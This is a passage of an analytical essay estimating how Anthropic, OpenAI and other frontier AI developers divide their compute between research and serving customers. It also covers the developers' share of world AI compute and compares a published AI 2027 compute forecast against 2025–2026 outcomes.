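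The filed figures are consistent with this estimate. *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, gives compute spending of $4.38 billion for the first nine months of 2025. Epoch AI's total of $6.8 billion for the year would leave $2.4 billion for the fourth quarter, between the $2.1 billion of the third quarter and the roughly $3.4 billion of the first quarter of 2026. Subtracting the filed figures for the first half of 2025 from Epoch AI's estimates would put paying customers' share at 38% in the second half, between the 44% before and the 27% after. The research share was therefore probably rising throughout the period.

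Another outside estimate was far off. In June 2026 the financial data company PitchBook (2026) put Anthropic's second-quarter gross margin at about 44%. At that margin, serving customers would have cost $6.5 billion on the quarter's revenue of $11.6 billion, more than the roughly $5.6 billion Anthropic spent on all its compute. The filing implies a margin of 85% for the first half. An error this large is a reason for caution about outside estimates for companies that have not published accounts, including OpenAI.

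### The third quarter and its expensive compute

Anthropic added its third-quarter results in an amendment on 2 November. Compute spending rose from about $5.6 billion in the second quarter to $9.9 billion, while revenue rose from $11.6 billion to $17.0 billion. Revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to $1.72. Sacra points out that gross margin can't be derived from this ratio, because the compute figure includes much more than serving. Calculating the new split between serving and other uses would require the quarter's cost of revenue, which Sacra's figures don't include.

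The table shows what the split would be under three assumptions about that cost.

| Assumption about the third quarter | Cost of revenue | As a share of revenue | Paying customers' share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same share of revenue as in the first half | $2.5 billion | 15% | 25% |
| Four percentage points higher | $3.2 billion | 19% | 32% |
| High enough to restore the split of early 2025 | $4.3 billion | 25% | 44% |

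The middle row comes from Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which fell from 19% to 15%. The main cause was expensive short-term compute, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). If all of that extra cost had come from serving paying customers, serving them would have accounted for about a third of compute spending, more than in the first half of 2026 but well below the level of early 2025. The true figure could be outside this range if other costs moved in the opposite direction.

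Short-term commitments accounted for $5.0 billion of the quarter's compute spending, or about half. According to Rijo, Anthropic says this capacity "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. Some of the growth in spending therefore came from paying more for the same chips. If short-term compute cost 50% more and Anthropic had bought none in the second quarter, its capacity would have grown by nearly 50% while its compute bill grew by 78%.

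These purchases are informative because they reflect a recent choice. Most of the compute Anthropic used in the first half came from contracts it had signed much earlier, but in the third quarter its managers decided at short notice to rent more at a high price. They could have met some customer demand by taking chips from research instead. Paying the premium suggests that they valued keeping those chips in research at no less than the price of short-term compute, unless the chips were unsuitable for customers or too hard to move. The company expects its use of short-term compute to keep growing in the near term, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*.

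### OpenAI moved the other way

Denain and Wu report that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to final training runs. Epoch AI finds that research's share of OpenAI's compute fell to about half in 2025, with inference using about the same amount. Anthropic's research share was rising over the same period.

OpenAI still spent more on research in 2025 than in 2024. It has committed to about $50 billion of compute spending for 2026, which Epoch AI describes as roughly triple its 2025 budget. The 2025 budget was therefore about $17 billion. About half of that, or roughly $8 billion, went to research, about two thirds more than in 2024.

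The journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, they show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Close to half of all costs, and about 81% of the cost of revenue, went to Microsoft. These totals don't show how much went to research and how much to serving customers, because a developer can use the same supplier's chips for both.

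Differences in accounting also make OpenAI's research share look higher relative to Anthropic's. When a customer uses Claude through a partner such as Amazon, Anthropic pays for the compute and books all the revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI booked only 20% of the revenue from such sales and did not pay for the compute, as Epoch AI explains. If counting partners' chips added 20% to OpenAI's total compute, a research share of 50% would drop to about 42%. The gap between the two companies is therefore probably wider than in the published estimates.

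The evidence on OpenAI's split in 2026 is only indirect, because the company filed its own prospectus confidentially. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was doubling roughly every month by October, which would increase research compute. Greg Brockman's memo making revenue the company's main measure suggests more compute for serving. Neither shows how the whole $50 billion was divided.

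OpenAI's budget is so large that its split strongly affects the research share of the frontier developers as a group. By the estimates above, research took about 53% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute spending in 2025. Suppose that Anthropic spends as much in the fourth quarter of 2026 as in the third and gives research 66% of its compute spending over the whole year. If OpenAI stayed at 50%, the combined share would rise to only 56%. If OpenAI fell to 45%, the combined share would remain at its 2025 level of 53%.

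The only figures for later years are leaked projections. Galileo Research (2026), an unsigned investment memo, relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI expected training costs of $121 billion in 2028, while Anthropic expected its own to peak at about $30 billion. The memo doesn't include matching serving costs, so these projections don't show what share would go to research.

Anthropic's projection may already be out of date. In the third quarter, the company spent on compute at an annual rate of $39 billion, two thirds of which is $26 billion. It also has $69.8 billion of commitments, nearly all for compute, due in the twelve months from the end of September. If research spending stopped at $30 billion, it would be only 43% of that amount, so Anthropic would have to shift strongly toward serving for the projection to come true. However, "training costs" may not include all research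 compute, so the research share could be higher.

### Smaller companies and SpaceX

MiniMax and Z.ai published detailed accounts when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. The table compares the two companies with the larger developers. Anthropic's half-year figures use estimates by Tom's Hardware, which count free users' activity as serving and all internal use as research.

| Company and period | Research compute | Serving compute | Research share | Research compute per dollar of revenue |
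|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% | $6.80 |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% | $2.70 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | At least $1.20 billion | At most $1.14 billion | At least 51% | $1.00 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $8 billion | About $8 billion | About 50% | $0.60 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least $5.93 billion | At most $3.02 billion | At least 66% | $0.40 |

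Z.ai and MiniMax had the highest research shares because they had few customers, not because they had the best automated researchers. Z.ai's revenue was only $27 million in the half-year, and a company has to develop a model before it can sell one. A high research share at one point in time is therefore weak evidence of a shift. Changes within one company are better evidence, and Anthropic's case is unusual because its research share rose while its revenue was growing very quickly.

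Final training runs took 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, according to Denain and Wu. They expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments because they can copy what works. Of the two, only MiniMax fits this pattern, and its share would be about 12% without one family of video models.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that SpaceX raised $86 billion when it went public in June 2026. SpaceX's accounts would be a poor guide to its research share even if they itemised costs in detail. When SpaceX rents a data centre to Anthropic, it records the running costs as part of its cost of revenue, although Anthropic may use the chips to train a model. An analyst who treated all of SpaceX's cost of revenue as serving would count any such training as serving, and would count the same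 chips twice when adding SpaceX's figures to Anthropic's.

### Why Anthropic's research share rose

Automated research is one possible explanation for the rise in Anthropic's research share. The others are cheaper serving, higher prices, buying chips long in advance, and internal use that the company books as research. The accounts provide a different test for each.

#### Cheaper serving and higher prices

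Anthropic earned $1.14 of revenue for each dollar it spent on serving paying customers in the first half of 2025 and $6.84 a year later, a sixfold increase. It could have achieved this by using a sixth as much compute for the same work, charging six times as much for it, or some combination of the two.

At least one of these changes must have happened, because at the 2025 ratio Anthropic would have needed $14.3 billion of serving compute to earn $16.29 billion, but its whole compute bill was $8.95 billion.

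Higher prices are unlikely to be the main cause. Nolan reports that price reductions on new models and contractual discounts lowered revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. But average prices could have risen over the year if customers moved to more expensive models. Fable 5.1 costs five times as much per token as Sonnet 5.5, according to Sacra. The accounts don't separate the amount of use from the average price, so higher average prices could be part of the cause.

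Cheaper serving freed chips and let Anthropic give research a larger share of its compute, but it doesn't explain why the company chose to do so, because demand exceeded supply and the chips could have served more customers. If Anthropic had kept 44% of its compute spending for paying customers, it would have spent about $1.5 billion more on serving them in the first half of 2026. At the average return, this would have earned another $10.5 billion. If the additional customers had paid only a third as much for the same compute, it would still have earned another $3.5 billion.

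Higher margins also make research easier to pay for. Suppose that a company has revenue R, keeps a fraction m of it after serving costs, and spends everything it keeps on research compute. Its research share is then:

mR / (mR + (1−m)R) = m

The highest research share a company can pay for from its own sales equals its gross margin. At Anthropic, this maximum rose from 12% to 85% in a year. Partner fees and marketing lower the 2026 maximum to about 82%, and salaries lower it further. Margins this high greatly weaken Inference Magazine's argument that most of a company's compute must serve customers because their payments have to fund research.

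The higher ceiling alone doesn't explain the rise. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic already used at least 51% of its compute for research. That was far more than its sales could pay for, and investors covered the difference.

#### Chips bought in advance

Anthropic bought much of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it chose the amount for the first half of 2026 roughly between mid-2024 and mid-2025. The company links its rising revenue per dollar of compute to these early purchases.

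Buying chips in advance cannot explain the rise in Anthropic's research share on its own, because the share rose during the shortage that followed. When customers want more than a company planned for and the number of chips is fixed, the company would normally take some chips from research. Advance buying could have contributed if serving became cheaper faster than planned and the spare chips were in clusters intended for training. This explanation became weaker in the third quarter, when Anthropic chose about half of its compute spending at short notice.

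#### Internal use of Claude

Some of what the accounts record as R&D is ordinary office work. If true research had stayed at 51% of compute and other internal use had grown from nothing to account for the whole increase in the recorded share, that other use would have cost about $1.3 billion in the first half of 2026.

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Divided among all of them, $1.3 billion is about $2,000 of compute per person per working day. A customer would have paid nearly seven times as much for the same compute, around $14,000 a day, which is about twice the level that put an OpenAI researcher in the top tenth of agent users in August. Anthropic's accountants and salespeople could not plausibly have each used that much for office work, so office work can explain only a small part of the rise.

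Even including research, inference for staff was probably a small part of Anthropic's compute spending. If its employees had used agents as heavily as OpenAI's researchers did, with a tenth of them using $7,000 of compute a day and the rest $600, the compute would have cost about $120 million over the half-year, little more than 1% of Anthropic's compute spending. The estimate excludes the experiments that the agents start, and it may miss some agents that aren't tied to any one employee.

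This could change quickly. If use doubled every month, as it recently did at OpenAI, it would grow 16-fold in four months, from 1.3% of the first-half bill to about 21% of it.

#### Automated research and other reasons to want more research

Automated research only partly fits the timing of the shift. Paying customers' share of compute had probably begun to fall in the second half of 2025, but Claude still led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research in February 2026, according to the company's own index. AI-led research therefore came too late to have started the shift, though it may matter more in later accounts. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September, according to Financial Express.

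AI that assists human researchers is a better candidate, since METR attributes most of the AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic to such assistance. If each researcher can design and analyse more experiments, the company has a reason to give them more chips.

But Anthropic would also have needed more research compute if its experiments had grown along with its models, or if it had feared that OpenAI would overtake it. Any of these would raise R&D spending, and the accounts don't show which ones did. Caution about safety may have kept the research share from rising further. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

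Weak demand could produce the same pattern in future accounts. Anthropic has committed to so much compute that its annual revenue needs to reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and Understanding AI raises the possibility that demand for its products is nearing saturation. If sales fell short, the company would still have to pay for most of the chips and would probably use the spare ones for research. Its research share would then rise even if research had become no more productive. A rising research share is much better evidence that a company values research highly if customers are still waiting for capacity, as in the first half of 2026, than if sales are slowing and prices are falling.

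## How much of the world's AI compute the frontier developers control

A company's decisions affect the share of the world's AI compute that goes to research only in proportion to how much compute the company uses. Most companies don't publish that amount, so Epoch AI estimates it from electric power, spending on cloud services and chip sales.

### From 1.9 gigawatts to 1.74 million H100e

OpenAI's compute is the easiest to estimate because the company has disclosed the power capacity of the data centres it uses, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this figure into a number of chips in three steps.

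The first step is to adjust OpenAI's disclosed figure of 1.9 gigawatts. OpenAI seems to round to the nearest 0.1 gigawatts, so the true value could be up to 50 megawatts higher or lower. Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that the figure covers only computing equipment and a 10% chance that it also includes cooling and other building needs, in which case the equipment would draw much less than 1.9 gigawatts. After these and other adjustments, the central estimate is 1,950 megawatts, with a 90% range of 1,441 to 2,291.

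The second step is to work out which chips use this power. OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia chips on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling. It allows between one and a half and six months for installation.

The third step is to divide the power by the amount each type of chip needs and convert the resulting number of chips into H100e. The table compares the H100, from Nvidia's Hopper generation, with the GB200, from the newer Blackwell generation. The power figures include each chip's share of the power used by the server and other equipment.

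| Chip | Power per chip | H100e per chip | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,453 watts | 1.00 | 688 |
| GB200 | 2,090 watts | 2.53 | 1,211 |

A megawatt of GB200s has almost 1.8 times the computing power of a megawatt of H100s, so the estimate depends on the assumed chip mix and installation time. OpenAI's whole fleet, which includes some older chips, averages about 890 H100e per megawatt. The final estimate is 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

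OpenAI's spending provides a separate check on the estimate from power. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI uses these totals to estimate how fast OpenAI was spending at the end of 2025, then divides that rate by the hourly price of a chip. The result is 1.64 million H100 equivalents, very close to the estimate from power.

The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the estimate from spending is 506,000 H100e and the estimate from power is 384,000. OpenAI's compute grew 3.2-fold in 2025 based on spending and 4.5-fold based on power. The difference matters for forecasts because the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled that year, so on the lower figure OpenAI barely gained on the rest of the world.

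### The other four developers

For Anthropic, Epoch AI starts with 1.4 gigawatts, an estimate from an OpenAI memo to investors. A competitor's estimate could be biased, so Epoch AI uses a wider range. About half of the capacity probably consisted of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide less computing power per watt than Nvidia's Blackwell chips. At 865 H100e per megawatt, the result is 1.19 million H100e. One Amazon campus in Indiana, which Anthropic probably had to itself, had about 470,000 of these.

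Anthropic's spending suggests a lower figure. Its reported cloud bill for 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's, although its power capacity was about three quarters of OpenAI's, according to the memo. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for each chip.

Google and Meta own most of the chips they use, but it is hard to work out how many go to their frontier developers. Google owned about 5.0 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which perhaps 3.4 million were running. About half of its compute went to the cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that Google DeepMind used 35% of the cloud half, mainly to run Gemini for businesses, and 57% of the other half. On those guesses, Google DeepMind used 46% of Google's running chips, or 1.58 million H100e.

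These percentages could easily be wrong. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepMind's training alone used roughly 40% of Google's compute. If DeepMind's total were 46%, that would leave only 6% for running Gemini. Epoch AI guesses that Meta Superintelligence Labs got about half of Meta's 1.7 million running H100 equivalents, plus a small amount of rented capacity.

SpaceXAI's estimate has the narrowest range because its parent company has published details of the two Colossus data centres, which had about 554,000 H100e. Epoch AI's documentation gives SpaceXAI a total of 635,000, slightly above the 615,000 in the published comparison of the five developers.

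### The world total

The world total comes from chip makers' sales. For Nvidia, Epoch AI starts with revenue from computing products, which was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. It splits the revenue among types of chip and uses their prices to estimate how many of each Nvidia sold. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* also covers Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. The high end of most of its ranges is about twice the low end, and Epoch AI is least confident about Amazon's chips.

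By the end of 2025, these companies had delivered chips equivalent to roughly 20 million H100e, but some were still in storage or waiting for installation. About 16 million H100e were running at the end of the year if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two.

The table uses 16 million and Epoch AI's estimates for the five developers.

| End of 2025 | H100e (millions) | 90% range (millions) | Share of world compute |
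|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |
| **All five** | **6.1** | | **38%** |
| Rest of the world | 9.9 | | 62% |

If the errors in the five estimates are independent, the combined figure is probably between about 5.2 and 7.5 million, or 33 to 47% of the world's compute. The world total is also uncertain. With a two-quarter delay, the five developers' share would be about 47%. A longer delay also means that Google and Meta had fewer chips running, which keeps the share from reaching 51%.

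### What the other chips do

Who owns AI compute is a poor guide to who uses it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Much of that compute served other companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

Epoch AI's estimates for Google and Meta allow a partial breakdown of the chips outside the five frontier developers, though Epoch AI doesn't attempt a full one. The figure for China comes from Chip Briefing's *Weekly* and covers chips that Chinese companies held, some of which may not have been running.

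| Use or user, end of 2025 | H100e (millions) | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|
| Five frontier developers | 6.1 | 38% |
| Meta's recommender systems and other core business | 0.8 | 5% |
| Google's internal uses outside DeepMind and the cloud | 0.7 | 5% |
| Chinese companies | 1.2 | 7% |
| Everyone else | 7.1 | 45% |

Recommender systems choose which posts, videos and advertisements people see. Meta trains its recommender systems on thousands of chips, and they use the transformer, the same basic design as language models. Meta credits them with much of the recent growth in its advertising business, which brings in more than $200 billion a year. It would therefore move all these chips to research only if it expected a very high return.

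The largest group is also the least understood. It includes the compute used by cloud customers and smaller AI developers, and the capacity Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models through its own cloud. Microsoft and Amazon also develop their own models, but Epoch AI doesn't know how much compute they use for this.

Some of the remaining chips run open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the teams behind vLLM and SGLang, two free programs for running such models, each claim their program runs on about 400,000 GPUs. These figures are only a rough guide to open-weight use, because SpaceXAI runs its own Grok models with SGLang on more than 100,000 GPUs.

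### How much of the world's compute went to research

The accounts suggest that research took about half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025 and at least two thirds of Anthropic's in the first half of 2026. The table applies each fraction to the five developers' 38% of world compute, then adds research elsewhere using assumed percentages.

| Research share at the five developers | Their research as a share of world compute | With 5% research in the rest of the world | With 10% research in the rest of the world |
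|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 19% | 22% | 25% |
| Two thirds | 26% | 29% | 32% |
| All of it | 38% | 41% | 44% |

This arithmetic is rough because it treats shares of spending as shares of chips and applies one research share to five very different companies. But the last row matters for any forecast that research will take most of the world's AI compute. Even if all five developers had stopped serving customers at the end of 2025, their research would have used only about 38% of that compute. For research to use more than half, the rest of the world would have had to do much more of it, or the five developers would have needed a larger share of the chips.

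Adding up separate figures for each company gives a similar result. Half of OpenAI's compute is about 0.87 million H100e. Anthropic used an estimated 60% of its compute for research in 2025, or about 0.71 million H100e. Epoch AI thinks DeepMind used very roughly 1 million for research, based partly on a line in the 2025 accounts of Alphabet, Google's parent company. That line came to $16.8 billion and consists mostly of shared AI research. If Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI each used half of their compute for research, the five developers' research would have taken about 21% of the world's compute.

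The 5% and 10% assumptions for the rest of the world could be too low. Chinese developers such as Z.ai and MiniMax use most of their compute for research. If Chinese companies as a whole used half of their compute for research, they alone would add almost four percentage points to the share of the world's AI compute used for research. Smaller developers elsewhere would add more.

### How the frontier developers' share can grow

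The five developers could use a larger share of the world's AI compute for research if their supply of chips grew faster than everyone else's. Epoch AI gives an illustration in which compute grows fourfold a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and threefold a year worldwide. The two companies' combined share then rises from 20% to more than 80% in five years.

The two companies would need a growing fraction of all new chips to keep this up. Quadrupling their compute means adding three times what they already have, while the world adds twice what it has. Their share of the compute added each year would therefore have to be 1.5 times their share of the compute that already exists.

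| Year | Share of world compute at the start of the year | Share of the year's new compute they need |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 30% |
| 2 | 27% | 40% |
| 3 | 36% | 53% |
| 4 | 47% | 71% |
| 5 | 63% | 95% |
| 6 | 84% | 126% |

In the sixth year, the two companies would need more new chips than the whole industry makes. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as chip production allowed. According to Epoch AI, continuing to quadruple their compute every year would require AI capital spending to more than double annually, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Spending by the largest cloud companies has been growing by about 70% a year. Epoch AI thinks the faster rate would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

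Chip factories are also slow to expand. The most advanced chips require lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. These machines need mirrors from the German company Carl Zeiss. Patel expects ASML to make about 100 of the machines a year by 2030. His interviewer objected that $6 billion invested in chip factories could eventually support more than $1 trillion of AI revenue, so someone should pay to expand production faster. Patel agreed that high profits would increase supply, but said the incentive takes years to reach suppliers at the far end of the chain.

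#### Growth in 2026

Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic each to end 2026 with more than 5 gigawatts, up from about 2 at OpenAI and less than 2 at Anthropic at the start of the year. He puts their combined share of the compute added during the year at about 30%, the same as in the first row of the table, although he measures in power instead of H100e. If the world adds 30 gigawatts, as he supposes, their share would be 9 gigawatts, and together they would end the year with nearly 13, well above his minimum of 10.

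The developers' spending is broadly consistent with rapid growth in their compute. Patel estimates that compute costs $10 million to $15 million a year per megawatt. At that price, the $50 billion OpenAI committed to spend in 2026 would pay for an average of 3.3 to 5 gigawatts over the year. Anthropic's third-quarter spending, about $40 billion at an annual rate, would pay for 2.6 to 4 gigawatts, or less if its expensive short-term capacity cost more than Patel's estimate. Anthropic would therefore need another large increase in the fourth quarter to pass 5 gigawatts.

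SpaceX's data centres had about 1.4 million H100e by the middle of 2026, of which about 1.1 million remained for SpaceXAI after the first rental to Anthropic. That rental moved chips from one frontier developer to another, so it didn't change the five developers' combined share. SpaceX has also agreed to rent about 280,000 H100e to Google from October, for $920 million a month. This second rental lowers the combined share if Google uses the chips for cloud customers or advertising, but not if it gives them to DeepMind.

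Epoch AI expects compute to grow fourfold at OpenAI and Anthropic and threefold worldwide. In a rough projection based on those rates, the two companies' share would rise from 18% to 24% by the end of 2026. If DeepMind and Meta grew at the worldwide rate and SpaceXAI still had 1.1 million H100e, the five developers would together have about 43%. Their research would take 21% of the world's compute if it used half of theirs, and 29% if it used two thirds. One year of very fast growth would therefore raise the ceiling by only about five percentage points.

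#### The price of a larger share

Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to take 40 to 50% of new compute in 2027 and to control most of the world's usable computing power by the end of 2028. To do that, they would have to outbid companies that can already make money by running open-weight models. He thinks they would have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt to reach a combined 100 gigawatts, or around 70% of the world's compute. If safety concerns or regulation kept their best models off the market, they might not earn enough to pay that price.

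Higher compute prices would also reduce gross margins, which would lower the maximum share of compute that developers could devote to research if sales alone had to pay for it. According to Patel, Anthropic's revenue has been as high as $50 million a year per megawatt used to serve customers. At that revenue, the maximum research share is 75% if compute costs $12.5 million per megawatt a year, and 20% if it costs $40 million. If revenue rose to $100 million per megawatt and the price of compute to $50 million, the maximum would be 50%.

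These limits leave out salaries and investors' money, and long contracts at old prices would delay the effect. A developer would still find it harder to buy most of the world's chips and use most of them for research than to do either alone, unless revenue per serving chip rises much faster than the price of compute.

### Where the two-thirds figure comes from

Many articles state that inference now takes about two thirds of all AI compute. That figure is poorly supported and doesn't measure research, so it doesn't establish that at most a third is available for research.

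It comes from a prediction by the consulting firm Deloitte that inference would account for roughly two thirds of compute in 2026, up from a third in 2023 and half in 2025. The only source Deloitte cites for these numbers is *Scaling AI without breaking the grid* (2025), a World Economic Forum opinion article by Rodrigo Liang, chief executive of the chip maker SambaNova. Liang wrote that training exceeded inference by about two to one in 2023, and that there was "an emerging consensus" that they would be roughly equal in 2025. He expected inference to lead from 2026, but gave no data and no two-thirds figure.

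Later reports repeated the prediction, and some stated it as fact. Business Today (2026) still presented it as Deloitte's forecast, but by August 2026 Activant Capital was stating that inference "now accounts for" roughly two thirds of all AI compute. Its footnote cites an earnings call by the cloud company CoreWeave, which had said that more than half of its own fleet served inference. CoreWeave is one supplier, and its customers aren't representative of all users of AI compute.

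Other estimates differ widely because they count different things. Futurum Group (2026) puts training at 41.4% of infrastructure spending on AI platforms, down from 73.9% in 2022. ABI Research's *Cloud AI External Workload Capacity Consumption by Type* (2026) covers the power capacity that outside customers use in the cloud and forecasts that inference will overtake training only by 2033.

Even an accurate two-thirds figure for inference would be weak evidence of the research share, because inference includes running research agents and generating synthetic data as well as serving customers. The figure would also be consistent with frontier developers using most of their compute for research. If the five developers had used two thirds of their compute for research at the end of 2025, all of it for training, that training would have taken 26% of the world's compute, leaving up to 74% for inference.

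## What published forecasts assume about the split

The most complete published forecast of how an AI company will divide its chips is Dean's from April 2025, written to support AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. The forecast describes an imaginary leading company, starting from estimates of OpenAI's compute in 2024.

| Use of the company's compute | 2024 | 2026 | Late 2027 | H100e in late 2027 |
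|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% | 3.0 million |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 22% | 3.3 million |
| Experiments | 4% | 6% | 35% | 5.3 million |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% | 0.9 million |
| **All research** | **65%** | **70%** | **83%** | **12.5 million** |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 13% | 2.0 million |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 4% | 0.6 million |

The forecast's summary gives a single figure of 20% for "training runs and external deployment", but its detailed table assigns 20% to training runs alone and 13% to external deployment (serving customers).

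The largest changes are within research. Pre-training falls from about 24% of the company's compute in 2024 to 1% in late 2027, because the company no longer starts large new runs and instead keeps improving the model it trained in 2026. The share used for experiments grows by more than this decline, so research's total share rises by 18 percentage points, 13 of them in 2027.

### How Dean chose the shares

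Dean calls the predictions of world chip production and each company's share uncertain but informed. The predicted division of the leading company's chips is "a best guess not an informed forecast", and it depends on AI improving as quickly as in the scenario.

The 2024 figures have some evidence behind them. For serving, Dean started with Sam Altman's February 2024 statement that OpenAI generated 100 billion words a day. He guessed that this roughly tripled by mid-year, then quadrupled after OpenAI released its reasoning models. That gives an average of about 2 trillion tokens a day, including the text users send, which is roughly what 75,000 H100s could process.

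The figure for training runs is less well supported. Dean describes 100,000 H100s spending four months on pre-training and two and a half months on reinforcement learning. That is 650,000 chip-months, or 22% of the 3 million available in a year to a company with an average of 250,000 chips. The forecast allocates 40% to training runs, so it must either include other runs or be too high.

The 2027 figures are judgments about what would become scarce. Dean expects the company to run short of compute for experiments once AI does most of the thinking, so he raises their share to 35% and keeps the agents' share at 6%. He expects serving to shrink to 13% because the company delays releasing its best models while they are speeding up its own research. These are reasonable arguments for the direction of the shift, but Dean doesn't calculate the percentages from them or compare what one more chip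 would earn in each use.

### A larger share of the world's chips

In the forecast, the leading company also acquires a growing share of the world's compute. Dean expects chips to become 1.35 times as efficient each year and production to grow 1.65-fold, which together increase the world's compute about 2.25-fold a year. The leading company's share grows 1.5-fold a year, from about 5% in 2024 to as much as 20% at the end of 2027, so its own compute grows about 3.4-fold a year.

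The company's growing share of the world's AI compute raises the world research share more than the change in the company's own split does. The company's research uses 3.3% of the world's AI compute in 2024 (65% of the company's 5% share) and 16.6% in late 2027 (83% of its 20% share). Of that 13.4-point increase, 11.1 points come from the company's larger share of the world's compute and 2.3 points from the change in how it divides that compute.

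Third, Dean expects Google to use 90% of its AI chips for general-purpose AI by the end of 2027, and Meta 80%. He estimates that in 2024 they used around 30% to develop general-purpose AI and most of the rest for recommender systems. The frontier developers at Google and Meta, together with OpenAI and xAI, would then control 54% of the world's AI compute, not counting Anthropic. If all four used 83% of their compute for research, that would be about 45% of the world's total. Extending the split to all four is speculative, because the forecast gives a detailed one only for the leading company.

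### How many AI researchers the chips could run

Dean estimates the number of AI researchers that chips can run from how fast the chips read memory rather than how fast they calculate. To write each token, a chip has to read the model and the recent text of every copy it is running, and this usually takes longer than the arithmetic.

The estimate uses a hypothetical chip that the company designs for itself in 2027. It has the computing power of 100 H100s and 17.8 terabytes of memory, which it can read at 720 terabytes a second. A model with 10 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up 5 terabytes at 4 bits each. Other uses take 1.8 terabytes, which leaves 11 terabytes for running copies of the model. Each copy needs about 25 gigabytes to work with 20,000 tokens of text, so one chip can run about 440 copies.

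The chip reads 16 terabytes for all the copies to write one token each, and it can do this 45 times a second. The company could instead spread the model over ten chips and run only ten copies on them. Each copy would write much faster, but the chips would produce far less in total.

| With 1,000 of these chips (100,000 H100e) | Many slow copies | Few fast copies |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 440,000 | 1,000 |
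| Tokens a second for each copy | 45 | 1,350 |
| Tokens a second in total | 20 million | 1.4 million |

For late 2027, Dean chooses a point between these extremes. With 10,000 chips and a model that has shrunk to 2 trillion parameters, the company runs 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second. But the forecast's summary gives about 1 million copies at 500 words a second. Even 600,000 copies would be 20 times the number of research agents reported on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026.

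These totals depend heavily on the imaginary chip and on the model becoming five times smaller as it approaches superintelligence. Ordinary H100s with the same computing power could read from memory only half as fast, so they would run about half as many copies at the same speed. But the estimate still gives a reason why the agents' share can stay small. With 5.3 million H100e for experiments, each of the 600,000 copies would have about nine to test its ideas. If the company doubled the number of copies by taking chips from experiments, each copy would have fewer than four.

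### The forecast against events in 2025 and 2026

Total compute has grown at least as fast as Dean expected. The division of chips has matched his forecast less well.

| | Forecast | Outcome or later estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | About 20 million delivered, 12 to 16 million running | About right |
| Growth of world stock in 2025 | 2.1-fold | About 3-fold | Ahead |
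| Leading company's average compute, 2025 | 1 million H100e | About 0.9 million (OpenAI) | About right |
| Its share of world compute, end of 2025 | 9% | 10 to 15% (OpenAI) | Slightly ahead |
| Its compute spending, 2026 | $30 to 40 billion | About $50 billion committed (OpenAI) | Ahead |
| Its serving share, 2025 | 30% | About 50% (OpenAI) | Wrong |
| Its serving share, 2026 | 28% | At most 34% in the first half (Anthropic) | Close |

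The estimates of world compute and of OpenAI's share come from Epoch AI. OpenAI's average for 2025 is based on assumed steady growth from 0.4 million H100e to 1.7 million over the year. If its compute quadruples again in 2026, the average will be about 3.8 million, against a forecast of 4 million. OpenAI's plans for 2027 also fit Dean's figure of about 10 gigawatts for the leading company. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expects its data centre capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts.

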